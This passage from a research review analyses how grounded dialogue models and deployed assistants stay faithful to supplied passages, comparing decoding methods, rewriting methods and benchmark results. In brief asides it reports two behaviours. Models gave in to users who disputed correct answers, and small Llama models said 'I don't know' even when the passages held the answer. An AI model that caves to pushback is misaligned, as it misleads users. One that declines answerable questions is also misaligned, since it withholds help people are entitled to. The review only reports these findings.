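A simpler explanation is that the hallucination rate counts citations of passages that don't exist, as the penalty in the reward does. Neither a model that cites nothing nor one that always cites the first passage would make that mistake. This is only a guess, because the paper defines the rate as the share of replies with unsupported claims, but it fits the numbers better. Pandya acknowledges that the study has no human evaluation. Without one, the rate of zero is not good evidence that the replies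 were faithful.

In a more informative experiment, Pandya also tested whether the citations depended on the passages by removing the cited passage and recording how often the citation disappeared from the reply. A model that still cites a removed passage has learned where citations usually go rather than what they refer to.

| Model | Citations that disappeared, before training (%) | After stage 3 (%) | After stage 4 (%) |
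|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Base | 64.7 | 88.9 | 88.9 |
| Flan-T5-Large | 65.6 | 90.9 | 90.9 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 96.0 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 69.6 | 72.2 | 63.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 73.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 76.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

After training, Mistral cited the expected passage in nearly every English reply, yet it never dropped the citation when the passage was removed. Gemma's rate of dropped citations was also zero, but that means much less because, according to a footnote, the trained model produced no citations on these 100 examples and so had none to drop.

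Pandya concludes that decoder-only models, which read the passages and write the reply in one continuous sequence, learn to format citations without basing them on the passages. The Flan-T5 models have a separate encoder to read the input. But LLaMA-3.2-1B is also decoder-only, and most of its citations did depend on the passage. With Gemma set aside, only Mistral supports the conclusion.

A high score on this test is limited evidence of faithfulness. A citation may disappear because its number is no longer in the prompt, whether or not the model used the passage's content. Changing a fact in the passage, as in the experiments on knowledge conflicts, would show whether the cited claim changes too.

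## Experiments with decoding and rewriting

Developers who can't retrain a dialogue model can still change how it picks tokens, or edit its replies afterwards. Like the interventions on attention heads, these methods don't change the model's weights. Several compare the model's predictions with and without the snippet.

### Why random sampling adds unsupported content

Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, tends to reuse the same phrases. Random sampling makes replies more varied, but sometimes picks a token that the snippet doesn't support. Suppose a reply contains five names or dates, and the model gives the right one a probability of 90% each time. Greedy decoding gets all five right, while sampling does so only 59% of the time ($0.9^5$).

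*Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (Yang, Si and Lin, 2025) gives an example in which a user remembers watching the Chicago Bulls in the 1990s. According to the knowledge snippet, Michael Jordan played 15 seasons for the Bulls and the Washington Wizards. With nucleus sampling, the model replied that Jordan had played for "several teams". With beam search, it wrote "Interesting!" and recited the snippet.

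They also compared greedy decoding with top-k sampling from the 50 most probable tokens, using conversations from FaithDial. A judge model they had trained on HalluDial labelled each reply as faithful or hallucinated. The diversity score rises as fewer words and phrases repeat.

| Model | Judged faithful, greedy (%) | Judged faithful, top-k (%) | Diversity, greedy | Diversity, top-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
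| Llama-2-7B | 86.9 | 75.3 | 31.4 | 36.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 89.8 | 87.0 | 34.2 | 35.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.2 | 91.5 | 34.4 | 36.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 90.5 | 85.4 | 37.7 | 40.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 91.2 | 88.7 | 36.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 91.9 | 91.6 | 37.8 | 38.5 |

Sampling lowered Llama-2-7B's faithfulness by almost 12 points but hardly affected that of the largest Qwen model. The benefit of sampling was also smaller for the Qwen model. Larger models probably put most of their probability on a single token at most positions, so a random draw seldom changes the reply.

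The type of sampling also matters. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 leaves only one candidate when the model gives one token a probability of at least 90%, whereas top-k sampling still keeps all 50. With nucleus sampling, the judge accepted 79.7% of Llama-2-7B's replies, and diversity was 35.6. With a variant that adjusts the randomness during the reply, acceptance was 82.0% and diversity was 34.1. For this model, less randomness meant more faithful but less varied replies.

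### Resampling until a reply passes

Random sampling can also help, because a model that writes a bad reply may write a better one on the next attempt. Rashkin and colleagues sampled up to about ten replies from T5, stopping when one passed automatic checks for the three properties behind their control tokens (no first person, high lexical precision and predicted entailment).

For T5 without control tokens, resampling raised human ratings of faithfulness from 3.66 to 4.14 out of 5 and ratings of objectivity from 2.82 to 3.82. Relevance hardly changed (4.84 before and 4.77 after). Control tokens alone made replies more faithful, but they require retraining. Adding resampling to control tokens reduced faithfulness somewhat but raised relevance from 4.66 to 4.82.

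The share of replies that the entailment classifier accepted rose from 45.1% to 74.7%. So on at least a quarter of turns, T5 wrote no reply that passed every check within ten attempts. If each attempt had even a one-in-five chance of passing, independently of the others, all ten would fail only about 11% of the time. On some turns, then, T5 must hardly ever have written a reply that passed. Rashkin and colleagues likewise suggest that resampling isn't enough unless training has already taught the model to write suitable replies.

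Those failures also take a lot of compute. If a quarter of turns use all ten attempts and the rest need only one, the system generates more than three replies per turn on average.

### Amplifying the snippet's effect

Resampling rejects whole replies, whereas context-aware decoding (CAD) changes the choice of each token. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the model twice at every step, once with the supplied text and once without it. Each run produces logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. CAD combines them as

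$$\ell_{\text{CAD}} = (1+a)\,\ell_{\text{with}} - a\,\ell_{\text{without}}$$

where $a$ controls the strength of the correction. Tokens that the text made more likely gain, and tokens that the model favoured anyway lose.

Suppose the next token is the number of seasons Jordan played. The snippet gives 15, but the model remembers 14. With the snippet, the logits are 2.0 for "14" and 2.2 for "15". Without it, they are 3.0 and 1.0. (These numbers are invented.) Greedy decoding with the snippet would narrowly choose 15, but sampling would choose 14 about 45% of the time. With $a = 0.5$, CAD gives:

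- for "14", $1.5 \times 2.0 - 0.5 \times 3.0 = 1.5$
- for "15", $1.5 \times 2.2 - 0.5 \times 1.0 = 2.8$

CAD therefore picks 15, and even with sampling the probability of 14 drops to about 21%.

Shi and colleagues tested CAD on news summaries and on question-answering passages in which Longpre and colleagues had swapped the answers, but not on dialogue. They set $a$ to 0.5 for the summaries and 1 for the swapped passages. On the swapped passages, the share of LLaMA-30B's answers that exactly matched the new answer rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. With the original passages, the model matched the correct answer only 23.8% of the time, so conflict with its memory wasn't the only obstacle. CAD raised that figure to 34.0%.

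The gain was much smaller for FLAN-T5, which had learned to follow instructions. The 11-billion-parameter version rose from 73.0% to 77.1% on swapped passages but fell from 85.5% to 82.5% on the originals. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's earlier training on those questions.

Their explanation suggests a more general weakness in CAD. It subtracts support from the right answer when the model already knows what the snippet contains. Suppose the model gives "1903" a probability of 0.92 with or without the Tour de France snippet, and gives another word from the snippet a probability of 0.06 with it and 0.001 without it. At $a = 1$, CAD ranks each token by the square of its probability with the snippet, divided by its probability without it. "1903" scores 0.92 and the other word scores 3.6, so CAD picks the wrong word.

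Nandwani and colleagues developed a very similar method for dialogue and added a safeguard against such choices. They score each token by a mixture of its likelihood and its pointwise mutual information with the document, the quantity behind their faithfulness measure:

$$(1-b)\log p_{\text{with}} + b\log\frac{p_{\text{with}}}{p_{\text{without}}} = \log p_{\text{with}} - b\log p_{\text{without}}$$

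The right-hand side ranks tokens in the same order as CAD if $b = a/(1+a)$, so setting $b$ to 0.5 gives the same ranking as setting $a$ to 1. The safeguard is to consider only the tokens that nucleus sampling would draw from when the model has the document. With a threshold of 0.9, only "1903" remains in the Tour de France example, so the other word can't be chosen. Nandwani and colleagues introduced this restriction to keep the output grammatical, but it also protects facts the model has already learned.

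They report that replies were more faithful than with standard decoding on three document-grounded dialogue datasets. On BEGIN, their faithfulness measure had an F1 of 0.70 for identifying fully supported replies, compared with 0.61 for Q². Leaving out the conversation history reduced its F1 to 0.64.

### Mixing the snippet with memory

CAD subtracts the predictions made without the snippet at every token, including tokens in greetings and in reactions to what the user said. This probably explains why its replies can read like recitations. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) notes that such methods often can't adapt to how much each token needs the context. It describes an alternative that estimates the context's relevance at each step from how much the predictions with and without it differ.

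Yang, Si and Lin take a similar approach in Collaborative Decoding (CoDe), but add the two streams of predictions instead of subtracting one from the other:

$$\ell_{\text{mix}} = w\,\ell_{\text{with}} + (1-w)\,\ell_{\text{without}}$$

The aim is to let the model phrase things as it would in ordinary conversation. The formula is equivalent to $\ell_{\text{without}} + w(\ell_{\text{with}} - \ell_{\text{without}})$. Setting $w$ to 1 gives ordinary decoding, and values above 1 give CAD. CoDe keeps $w$ below 1, so the mixture on its own gives the snippet less influence than ordinary decoding does.

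In the example about Jordan, a weight of 0.7 gives 2.3 for "14" and 1.84 for "15", so the mixture picks the wrong number. It would pick 15 only with a weight above 0.91.

CoDe has two ways of dealing with this. One is to recalculate the weight at every token:

$$w = \frac{\delta\, C_{\text{with}}}{C_{\text{without}} + \delta\, C_{\text{with}}}, \qquad C = \sqrt{\frac{p_{\max}}{H}}, \qquad \delta = 3e^{D}$$

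$C$ measures confidence and is high when the top token's probability $p_{\max}$ is high and the entropy $H$ is low. $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two sets of predictions agree and grows as they differ. The snippet therefore gets more weight when the model is confident with it, or when it changes the predictions a lot.

This doesn't help in the example. If 14 and 15 are the only options, the model's confidence is 0.74 with the snippet and 1.29 without it, and the weight comes to about 0.66. Because confidence is higher without the snippet, the formula gives the snippet slightly less weight than before.

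CoDe therefore also reranks the four most probable tokens. It multiplies each token's probability by 0.4, then adds 0.3 times the sum of two rewards. One reward measures the similarity between the token's internal vector and those of the snippet's tokens, and the other measures how strongly the token attends to the snippet. After the mixture, 14 has a probability of 63% and 15 has 37%. If the rewards add up to 0.9 for 14 and 1.4 for 15, their final scores are 0.52 and 0.57, so CoDe picks 15.

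The table shows results for Llama-2-7B on FaithDial. Coherence measures how close a reply is in meaning to the conversation. The reuse score is higher when a reply uses the snippet's words without copying long passages.

| Decoding | Judged faithful (%) | Diversity | Coherence | Reuse without copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 86.9 | 31.4 | 57.3 | 30.0 |
| CAD | 90.4 | 29.2 | 52.8 | 21.7 |
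| CoDe | 90.8 | 35.6 | 57.6 | 29.9 |
| CoDe, snippet stream only | 90.8 | 34.7 | 56.8 | 27.3 |
| CoDe, no reranking | 85.5 | 35.6 | 58.0 | 33.9 |

CAD and CoDe are almost equal on faithfulness, but CoDe does much better on everything else. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to CAD, because CoDe used the settings that had worked best on FaithDial, while CAD used $a = 1$, the value that Shi and colleagues chose for knowledge conflicts. CAD might have copied less with a lower value.

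Reranking accounts for the gain in faithfulness. Without it, the mixture was less faithful than greedy decoding, as expected from its formula. CoDe's central idea, mixing in the model's memory, contributed surprisingly little. When Yang, Si and Lin removed the memory stream and kept the reranking, faithfulness stayed the same, diversity fell by at most a point, and the largest loss was 2.6 points on the reuse score.

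FaithDial's critic gave the replies with a judged faithfulness of 90.8% an average entailment score of 32.4 out of 100, compared with 28.5 for greedy decoding and 32.1 for CAD. The two measures rank these methods in the same order but give different estimates of how often the replies are faithful, so the 90.8% doesn't mean that only 9% of replies contained hallucinations.

Five human annotators compared replies to 200 FaithDial turns and also preferred CoDe to every alternative for faithfulness. For creativity, they chose it 1.25 times as often as greedy decoding and 5.5 times as often as CAD. For naturalness, they chose it 1.5 times as often as greedy decoding.

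CoDe's advantage is smaller with newer models. With Llama-3.1-8B, the judge accepted 92.2% of replies from greedy decoding, 93.3% from CAD and 94.0% from CoDe. With Qwen-2.5-14B, the figures were 91.9%, 91.9% and 92.6%. In all five newer models, CoDe's replies were still more diverse than those from greedy decoding or CAD, and at least as coherent.

Yang, Si and Lin say CoDe requires no extra generation budget, but they give no decoding times. Like CAD, it has to calculate two sets of predictions for every token. It also needs the model's attention weights and internal vectors, which commercial APIs don't usually provide.

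### Allowing correct facts from memory

DoGe, an earlier method by Yang and colleagues, lets a model set the snippet aside completely for some tokens. It calculates the model's confidence with and without the snippet as

$$F = \sqrt{\frac{p_{\max}}{H+1}}$$

DoGe samples each token from predictions made without the snippet if confidence in those predictions is above a threshold, or if adding the snippet lowers confidence. Otherwise it uses the predictions made with the snippet and reranks the top four tokens. The reranking favours tokens that attend to the snippet and bring the reply closer to it in meaning, and penalises repetition.

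Yang and colleagues tested DoGe with Llama-2-7B on FaithDial. They used FaithDial's critic to measure whether the snippet supported the replies, and GPT-4 to judge the factuality of 200 replies. A reply could be true even if the snippet didn't support it.

| Decoding | Supported, according to critic (%) | Factual, according to GPT-4 (%) | Distinct word pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 36.5 | 89.0 | 39.0 |
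| Beam search | 46.2 | 89.5 | 40.0 |
| Nucleus sampling | 29.2 | 79.5 | 43.5 |
| DoGe | 48.0 | 91.0 | 47.5 |
| DoGe, always using the snippet | 47.7 | 90.5 | 43.4 |
| DoGe, no reranking | 35.1 | 89.0 | 42.9 |

The best evidence for allowing parametric knowledge is the comparison between DoGe and the version that always used the snippet. Access to memory raised the share of distinct word pairs by about four points without reducing factuality or support. Facts from memory should have lowered support, so perhaps most of the tokens that DoGe took from memory were ordinary conversational words.

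The rule relies on confidence, but a model can be confident and wrong. In the example about Jordan, adding the snippet lowers confidence from 0.76 to 0.53, so DoGe samples from memory and chooses 14 about 88% of the time. A snippet can lower confidence by contradicting the model's memory, but Yang and colleagues interpret such a drop as a sign that the snippet is irrelevant or that the token conveys no knowledge.

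Outdated knowledge creates the same risk. In an example from Shi and colleagues, LLaMA answered that Argentina had won two World Cups, although the document listed three. If LLaMA was confident in that answer, DoGe's rule would keep it. The results on FaithDial don't rule this out, because the dataset's snippets come from Wikipedia and probably rarely contradict what a model has learned.

Yang and colleagues also warn that DoGe is likely to repeat any false information in the snippet.

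Whether a system should use facts from memory depends on its purpose. *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses* (2024) separates methods such as CAD, which assume that the context should support the text, from methods for responses that can go beyond the context. DoGe is one of the second kind, so it is best suited to casual conversation. A narrower rule might let the model use memory for greetings and comments but not for names, dates or numbers. That would keep some of the variety and prevent the error about Jordan.

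DoGe took 1.61 seconds per reply, compared with 1.02 for greedy decoding, 1.04 for nucleus sampling and 1.58 for beam search. It makes its two sets of predictions in parallel, which limits the delay but not the computation.

### Rewriting the finished reply

Some systems edit a reply after the model has finished it. *Post-hoc Utterance Refining Method by Entity Mining for Faithful Knowledge Grounded Conversations* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called REM. A checker named DAE scores each reply from 0 to 1 by whether the snippet entails the grammatical relations between the reply's words. If the score is below 0.5, a second model rewrites the reply using the snippet.

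The second model is a version of BART trained both to mark the people, places, organisations and other names in the snippet and to turn a draft into the gold response. The table shows average scores for drafts from another BART model before and after rewriting. "Names conveyed" counts names that occur in both the snippet and the gold response.

| Dataset | DAE score | Names conveyed (%) | Distinct word pairs |
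|---|---|---|---|
| FoCus | 0.60 → 0.83 | 7.5 → 23.4 | 0.80 → 0.73 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 0.84 → 0.87 | 14.2 → 14.6 | 0.78 → 0.77 |
| CMU-DoG | 0.26 → 0.40 | 3.4 → 5.0 | 0.83 → 0.70 |

The gain was largest on FoCus, a set of conversations about landmarks. The drafts for Wizard of Wikipedia already scored well, so REM had less to fix. The DAE scores somewhat overstate the improvement, because the method also uses DAE to choose which replies to rewrite. But people compared 100 pairs of replies from each dataset and preferred the rewritten version in most cases. Marking names made little difference, since training without that task still gave a DAE score of 0.82 on FoCus.

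REM's rewriter receives the snippet and the draft but not the conversation, so it can't check whether the new reply answers the user. It can also leave unsupported content in place. In one CMU-DoG example, the draft recommended the second and third Avengers films. REM kept the recommendation, added that they were "really good as well", and asked about a scene from the snippet. The new reply was more informative but also contained more unsupported content.

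This may come from the training data, since many gold responses in CMU-DoG and Wizard of Wikipedia contain unsupported content. When Jang and colleagues rewrote every CMU-DoG reply with a model trained on FoCus, the average DAE score was 0.83, compared with 0.43 for a model trained on CMU-DoG. However, ROUGE-L overlap with the gold responses fell from 12.4 to 7.1.

A chat model can also do the rewriting without extra training. Jang and colleagues had ChatGPT revise its own low-scoring replies to Wizard of Wikipedia turns, which raised the average DAE score from 0.36 to 0.47. When they had it extract the snippet's key names first, the score rose to 0.63.

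Jang and colleagues don't report how long rewriting takes. Every reply needs a check, and those that fail need a second round of generation. The system also can't show the user a reply word by word as the model writes it, because rewriting may replace the whole text.

*Achieving Conversational Goals with Unsupervised Post-hoc Knowledge Injection* (Majumder, Jhamtani and colleagues, 2022) presents POKI, a method designed to make replies more informative. POKI has no trigger, so it edits every reply. It uses the conversation and the draft reply to search for new knowledge, either in a collection of user reviews or by prompting GPT-2, and selects several relevant snippets that differ from one another. For each snippet, it repeatedly adjusts the internal vectors behind the draft's tokens to make the snippet's wording more likely while keeping the reply consistent with earlier turns. It then chooses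 the version with the best combination of likelihood and varied wording.

On Wizard of Wikipedia, annotators found POKI's reply more engaging than BART's in 87.8% of comparisons and less engaging in 8.3%. Majumder and colleagues also had 60 people hold conversations, half of them with POKI and half with a baseline. In the knowledge-grounded conversations, users said they had reached their goal 76% of the time with POKI and 56% with BART.

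These results don't show that POKI is faithful, because the method adds knowledge that the original snippet may not contain, and some of it is false. Annotators judged only 83% of the selected GPT-2 snippets factually correct, compared with 98% of those from text collections. Applying the same editing technique to a trusted snippet could avoid that problem, but Majumder and colleagues didn't test this.

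POKI took 35.7 milliseconds per token on Wizard of Wikipedia, about 50% longer than the 23.6 milliseconds for a model that replies directly. Its replies were also usually longer than the best baseline's, so the delay for a complete reply would be even greater.

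## Measurements of current language models and deployed assistants

Most of the dialogue models in the experiments above are small by today's standards. Evidence about larger, newer models comes mainly from public benchmarks, which use longer documents and more practical questions than the small talk in Wizard of Wikipedia. The scores below date from January 2025 to June 2026, and developers have released newer models since.

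### FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google DeepMind, tests whether a model can write a long reply based entirely on one document. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 1,719 requests written by people about web documents on subjects such as finance, medicine and law. The documents average 2,500 tokens and can be as long as 32,000. Every prompt includes an instruction to use only the document. Half of the examples are private so that developers can't tune their models to them.

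Judge models first decide whether the prompt supports every claim in the reply. A single unsupported claim makes the reply count as inaccurate. Greetings and opinions need no support, so the test is more lenient about small talk than the audit by Dziri and colleagues. The judges then decide whether the reply adequately addresses the request. If not, the reply counts as inaccurate even if the document supports all its claims.

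This disqualification rule is meant to stop models from scoring well by saying very little. In one example, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell. The reply "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" follows from the company's report, but it gives no reasons, so it fails.

In the original version, the rule lowered scores by only 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. It probably missed many bad replies. On 450 labelled replies, the individual judges seem to have missed 63% to 81% of those that didn't address the request. Jacovi and colleagues disqualified a reply only if all three judges rejected it, so the combined filter would have caught fewer than a fifth of such replies. The judges also saw the request without the document, which would make it hard to notice when a reply left out important facts.

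*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept the requests but replaced the three judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Google DeepMind (2025) published results for 15 models on 9 December 2025. The table shows ten of them, along with their scores on a companion test of hard factual questions answered from memory. The margin of error is about two points for most of these scores and 3.3 points for Claude 4.5 Opus on grounding.

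| Model | Grounded in the document (%) | Correct from memory (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 30.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet (thinking) | 61.8 | 29.0 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 43.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 51.5 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 |

Newer models did not always do better. Gemini 3 Pro scored five points below Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5. Knowing more facts didn't reliably help either. OpenAI's o3 answered nearly twice as many questions from memory as Claude 4.5 Sonnet did, but far fewer of its replies kept to the document. It also used little of its source text in the CoPE experiments. Reasoning before answering can't by itself explain o3's low score, because Gemini 2.5 Pro does it too.

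The scores are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often each one is faithful. Cheng and colleagues checked the new judges against human labels on 320 replies. The reported precision and recall imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash passed about half of the unsupported replies and rejected 17% of the supported ones, while GPT-5 passed about a third of the unsupported replies and rejected 27% of the supported ones. With those error rates, a model that never made an unsupported claim would score only about 78%, not far above Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a model that made one in every reply would score about 42%. o3 scored below 42%, so the judges' error rates probably vary from model to model, unless many of o3's replies were disqualified.

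The choice of judges may also favour some developers. In the original version, models rated their own replies about 3% higher than those of other models. That version had a Claude judge, but the new one has judges only from Google and OpenAI. A bias of that size is too small to explain the 12-point gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, but it could matter for closer comparisons. Because the judges changed, scores from the two versions also can't be compared. The new version's scores are lower than the original's best of 83.6%, but this doesn't show that models have become less faithful.

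The same difficulty affects other leaderboards. Vectara, an AI company, has models summarise articles and counts a summary as hallucinated if its detector scores the summary below 0.5 out of 1. Its later paper, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, introduces a different judge because such detectors have limitations. The new judge works from hallucinations that people have annotated.

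### Conversations with supplied passages

FACTS Grounding consists of single requests, so it doesn't test whether a model can follow a conversation. *MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this, built at IBM. Trained annotators chatted with a live system that retrieved passages and drafted replies with Mixtral 8x7B. On each turn, they wrote a question, corrected the set of passages and edited the draft if necessary. They edited 92% of the drafts, and reviewers then checked the conversations.

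The resulting 110 conversations average 7.7 turns and are based on Wikipedia, financial forum posts, government websites and technical documentation. The relevant passages change during a conversation, with about 17 different ones per conversation. A reply may draw on the passages or earlier turns, as in the definition by Nandwani and colleagues.

Each of the 842 turns is a separate test. The model receives the passages and the earlier turns with the annotators' corrected replies, then answers the latest question. Its own mistakes therefore can't affect later turns, although they could in real use.

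Three annotators rated each reply in a sample of 20 conversations on scales from 1 to 4. The results are for questions that the passages could at least partly answer. The last column shows how often annotators preferred a reply in paired comparisons.

| Writer | Faithful | Appropriate | Natural | Complete | Preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 59.3 |
| GPT-4o | 3.5 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 47.8 |
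| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 47.4 |

The models' replies were as natural and appropriate as the human ones, but slightly less faithful and complete. GPT-2 did much worse in the audit of Wizard of Wikipedia, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. MTRAG's users ask for information, and a question about a government programme is less likely to prompt a made-up personal detail, such as a hobby.

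All nine models did much worse on questions with no answer in the document collection than on answerable ones. Katsis and colleagues gave a reply to an unanswerable question full marks if it admitted not knowing and zero if it attempted an answer. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B scored low on these questions, though higher than models from other families. The smaller Llama models scored higher than both, but only because they said "I don't know" too often, including when the passages contained the answer.

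In one version of the test, the models received no passages for unanswerable questions, so any facts in their answers must have come from memory, earlier turns or invention. This version comes closer than most benchmarks to isolating parametric knowledge, but models may behave differently when they do have a passage.

Katsis and colleagues also tested whether finding the passages automatically affected the results. The table covers 426 turns under three conditions: only the relevant passages, the relevant passages mixed with other search results, and search results alone. One automatic score measures how faithful the model's reply is to the passages it received, and the other measures overall quality by comparing the reply with the annotators' reply. Both scores range from 0 to 1 and include the rule about unanswerable questions.

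| Writer | Faithfulness: relevant / mixed / search | Quality: relevant / mixed / search |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 0.86 / 0.87 / 0.67 | 0.94 / 0.94 / 0.94 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 / 0.69 / 0.65 | 0.73 / 0.68 / 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.69 / 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.70 / 0.68 / 0.63 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.65 / 0.71 / 0.64 | 0.71 / 0.69 / 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 / 0.51 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.56 / 0.54 |

Extra passages lowered the quality of the larger models' replies but not their faithfulness scores, perhaps because a longer text supports more claims. The annotators' replies were the same in every condition, but their faithfulness score fell with search results alone, probably because the search had missed passages they had relied on. This drop makes GPT-4o seem almost as faithful as the annotators in that condition.

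On average, the top five search results contained 89% of the relevant passages for opening questions but only 47% for later ones, even after a model had rewritten each question to make sense on its own. This makes the rule about "I don't know" unfair in the search condition. If the collection contains the answer but the search misses it, a model that answers "I don't know" scores zero even though it is being faithful to what it received.

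Retrieval explains only part of the decline. Even when given the relevant passages, almost all the models did better on opening questions than on later ones. The models' own errors can't have caused this gap, because the earlier replies in the prompt had been corrected. Katsis and colleagues attribute the gap to the need to interpret each question in light of the conversation.

They also generated 200 artificial conversations from the same documents. Every model scored higher for faithfulness on these than on the human conversations. The artificial conversations were shorter, drew on fewer passages and rarely contained truly unanswerable questions. Tests built from artificial conversations may therefore make models look more faithful than they are.

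### MTRAG's successors in 2026

SemEval-2026 Task 8, a competition based on MTRAG, included one track with supplied passages and another in which systems had to find their own. Systems also had to recognise questions that were unanswerable or too vague, and say so or ask for clarification (*uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, 2026).

*RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) describes the system that came first among 26 teams in the track with supplied passages. The system generated replies with seven language models, each under two prompts, and GPT-4o-mini chose one reply for each turn. It scored 0.78, compared with 0.64 for the best baseline, and outperformed each model the team tried on its own. The method resembles the resampling method of Rashkin and colleagues and has similar computational demands. The gain may be partly specific to the competition, because language models also supplied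 some of the official scores and may rate highly the same kinds of replies that GPT-4o-mini chooses.

Systems that searched for their own passages faced a harder task. According to *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), the organisers ranked these systems by the harmonic mean of several measures of quality and faithfulness, which is low if any one measure is low. Elchafei, Emam and colleagues report a score of 0.32 in *H-RAG at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026). A language-model judge gave their system's replies 0.65 for quality, but the replies scored only 0.27 for faithfulness and 0.25 for similarity to the reference replies and passages. The difference between 0.78 and 0.32 cannot be attributed to retrieval alone, because the two teams also used different models and prompts.

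The benchmark *MTRAG-UN* (2026) focuses on the situations that MTRAG covered least well. Its annotators had to include at least two unanswerable questions in each conversation. Other conversations end with an underspecified question, which annotators either wrote with the conversation or added to an existing one. In some turns, the user misunderstands or disputes the previous answer, for example by insisting that a film "was filmed in new york". Models in Perez's experiment often gave in to such challenges, but ordinary faithfulness tests rarely include them.

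### Finding a source and reporting it correctly

Assistants with web search must find sources as well as use them. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad et al., 2026) measures errors in both steps. The benchmark has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. After the model answers, another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. Each prompt requires citations for factual claims.

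For every domain except programming, an automatic judge checks up to five claims per reply. It looks for the cited source, reads the full text where possible, including PDFs, and records two kinds of failure:

- A reference failure means that the cited source doesn't exist or that its details are wrong.
- A content failure means that the source doesn't support the claim.

In one content failure, a model correctly cited the paper behind SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, but wrote that the questions covered time-sensitive knowledge. The paper requires answers that don't change over time.

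The table shows the percentage of claims with either failure for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested with web search in a study published in February 2026. The programming figures are percentages of replies, not claims, that used non-existent software packages or functions, so they aren't comparable with the rest.

| Model with web search | Legal cases | Research papers | Medical guidelines | Programming |
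|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 |

Fan and colleagues left out Gemini with web search because their judge couldn't open the links it returned. They also left out open-weight models, whose interfaces had no built-in search. The results therefore don't show how those models would perform with the same sources.

For research papers, where separate figures are available for the two kinds of failure, misstated content was much more common than a missing or incorrect source. Content failures affected 29.5% of Claude's claims and 51.6% of GPT's, while reference failures affected 7.0% and 6.4%. Some claims had both. Subtracting reference failures from the totals leaves about 23% of Claude's claims and 46% of GPT's that cited a real source but misreported it.

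This doesn't mean that the models ignored text they were given. Fan and colleagues note that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from their search results. A model may have seen only an abstract or a short extract and guessed the rest, whereas the judge could check the claim against the whole paper. Claude also cited more encyclopaedia pages and GPT more research papers, so part of the gap between them may reflect their choice of sources. To separate these causes, researchers would have to record what text each model received.

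The judge was fairly reliable on the small sample checked by people. Two postgraduate students labelled about 120 claims from ten replies about research papers. The judge matched their agreed labels for 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content decisions, while the students agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5% respectively. Errors by the judge could change the content figures by several percentage points but are unlikely to account for a rate of 46%.

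Unlike in MTRAG, the model's own earlier replies stay in the conversation, so mistakes can carry over. On the tasks with citations, hallucination increased in later turns, and 3% to 20% of incorrect references from the first reply reappeared, depending on the model. These results include models without web search. On programming tasks, hallucination decreased in later turns, probably because users' requests became narrower.

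### News answers from deployed assistants

Benchmarks usually test models through programming interfaces, but most people use finished products with their own search systems and hidden instructions. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published a study of four such products, ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages. Their journalists rated more than 3,000 answers to questions about the news, as Advanced Television's *Study* (2025) reports. The criteria included accuracy, sourcing and whether the answer distinguished opinion from fact.

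The EBU and BBC found at least one significant problem in 45% of the assistants' answers. The most common were sourcing problems, such as missing citations and claims attributed to the wrong outlet, which affected 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems, such as invented details and outdated information, affected 20%, according to The Sofia Globe's *Study*. When the journalists also counted minor problems, they found at least one problem in 81% of answers, according to ASIS International.

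Gemini raised the average considerably. It had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly with sourcing. Significant sourcing problems affected 72% of its answers, compared with less than 25% for each of the other assistants. If each assistant gave about the same number of answers, the other three had significant problems of any kind in roughly 35% of theirs. Gemini's results contrast with its high scores on FACTS Grounding two months later. The tests may have covered different Gemini models. More basically, a model can keep closely to a document it is given and still be part of an assistant that retrieves the wrong article or omits the link.

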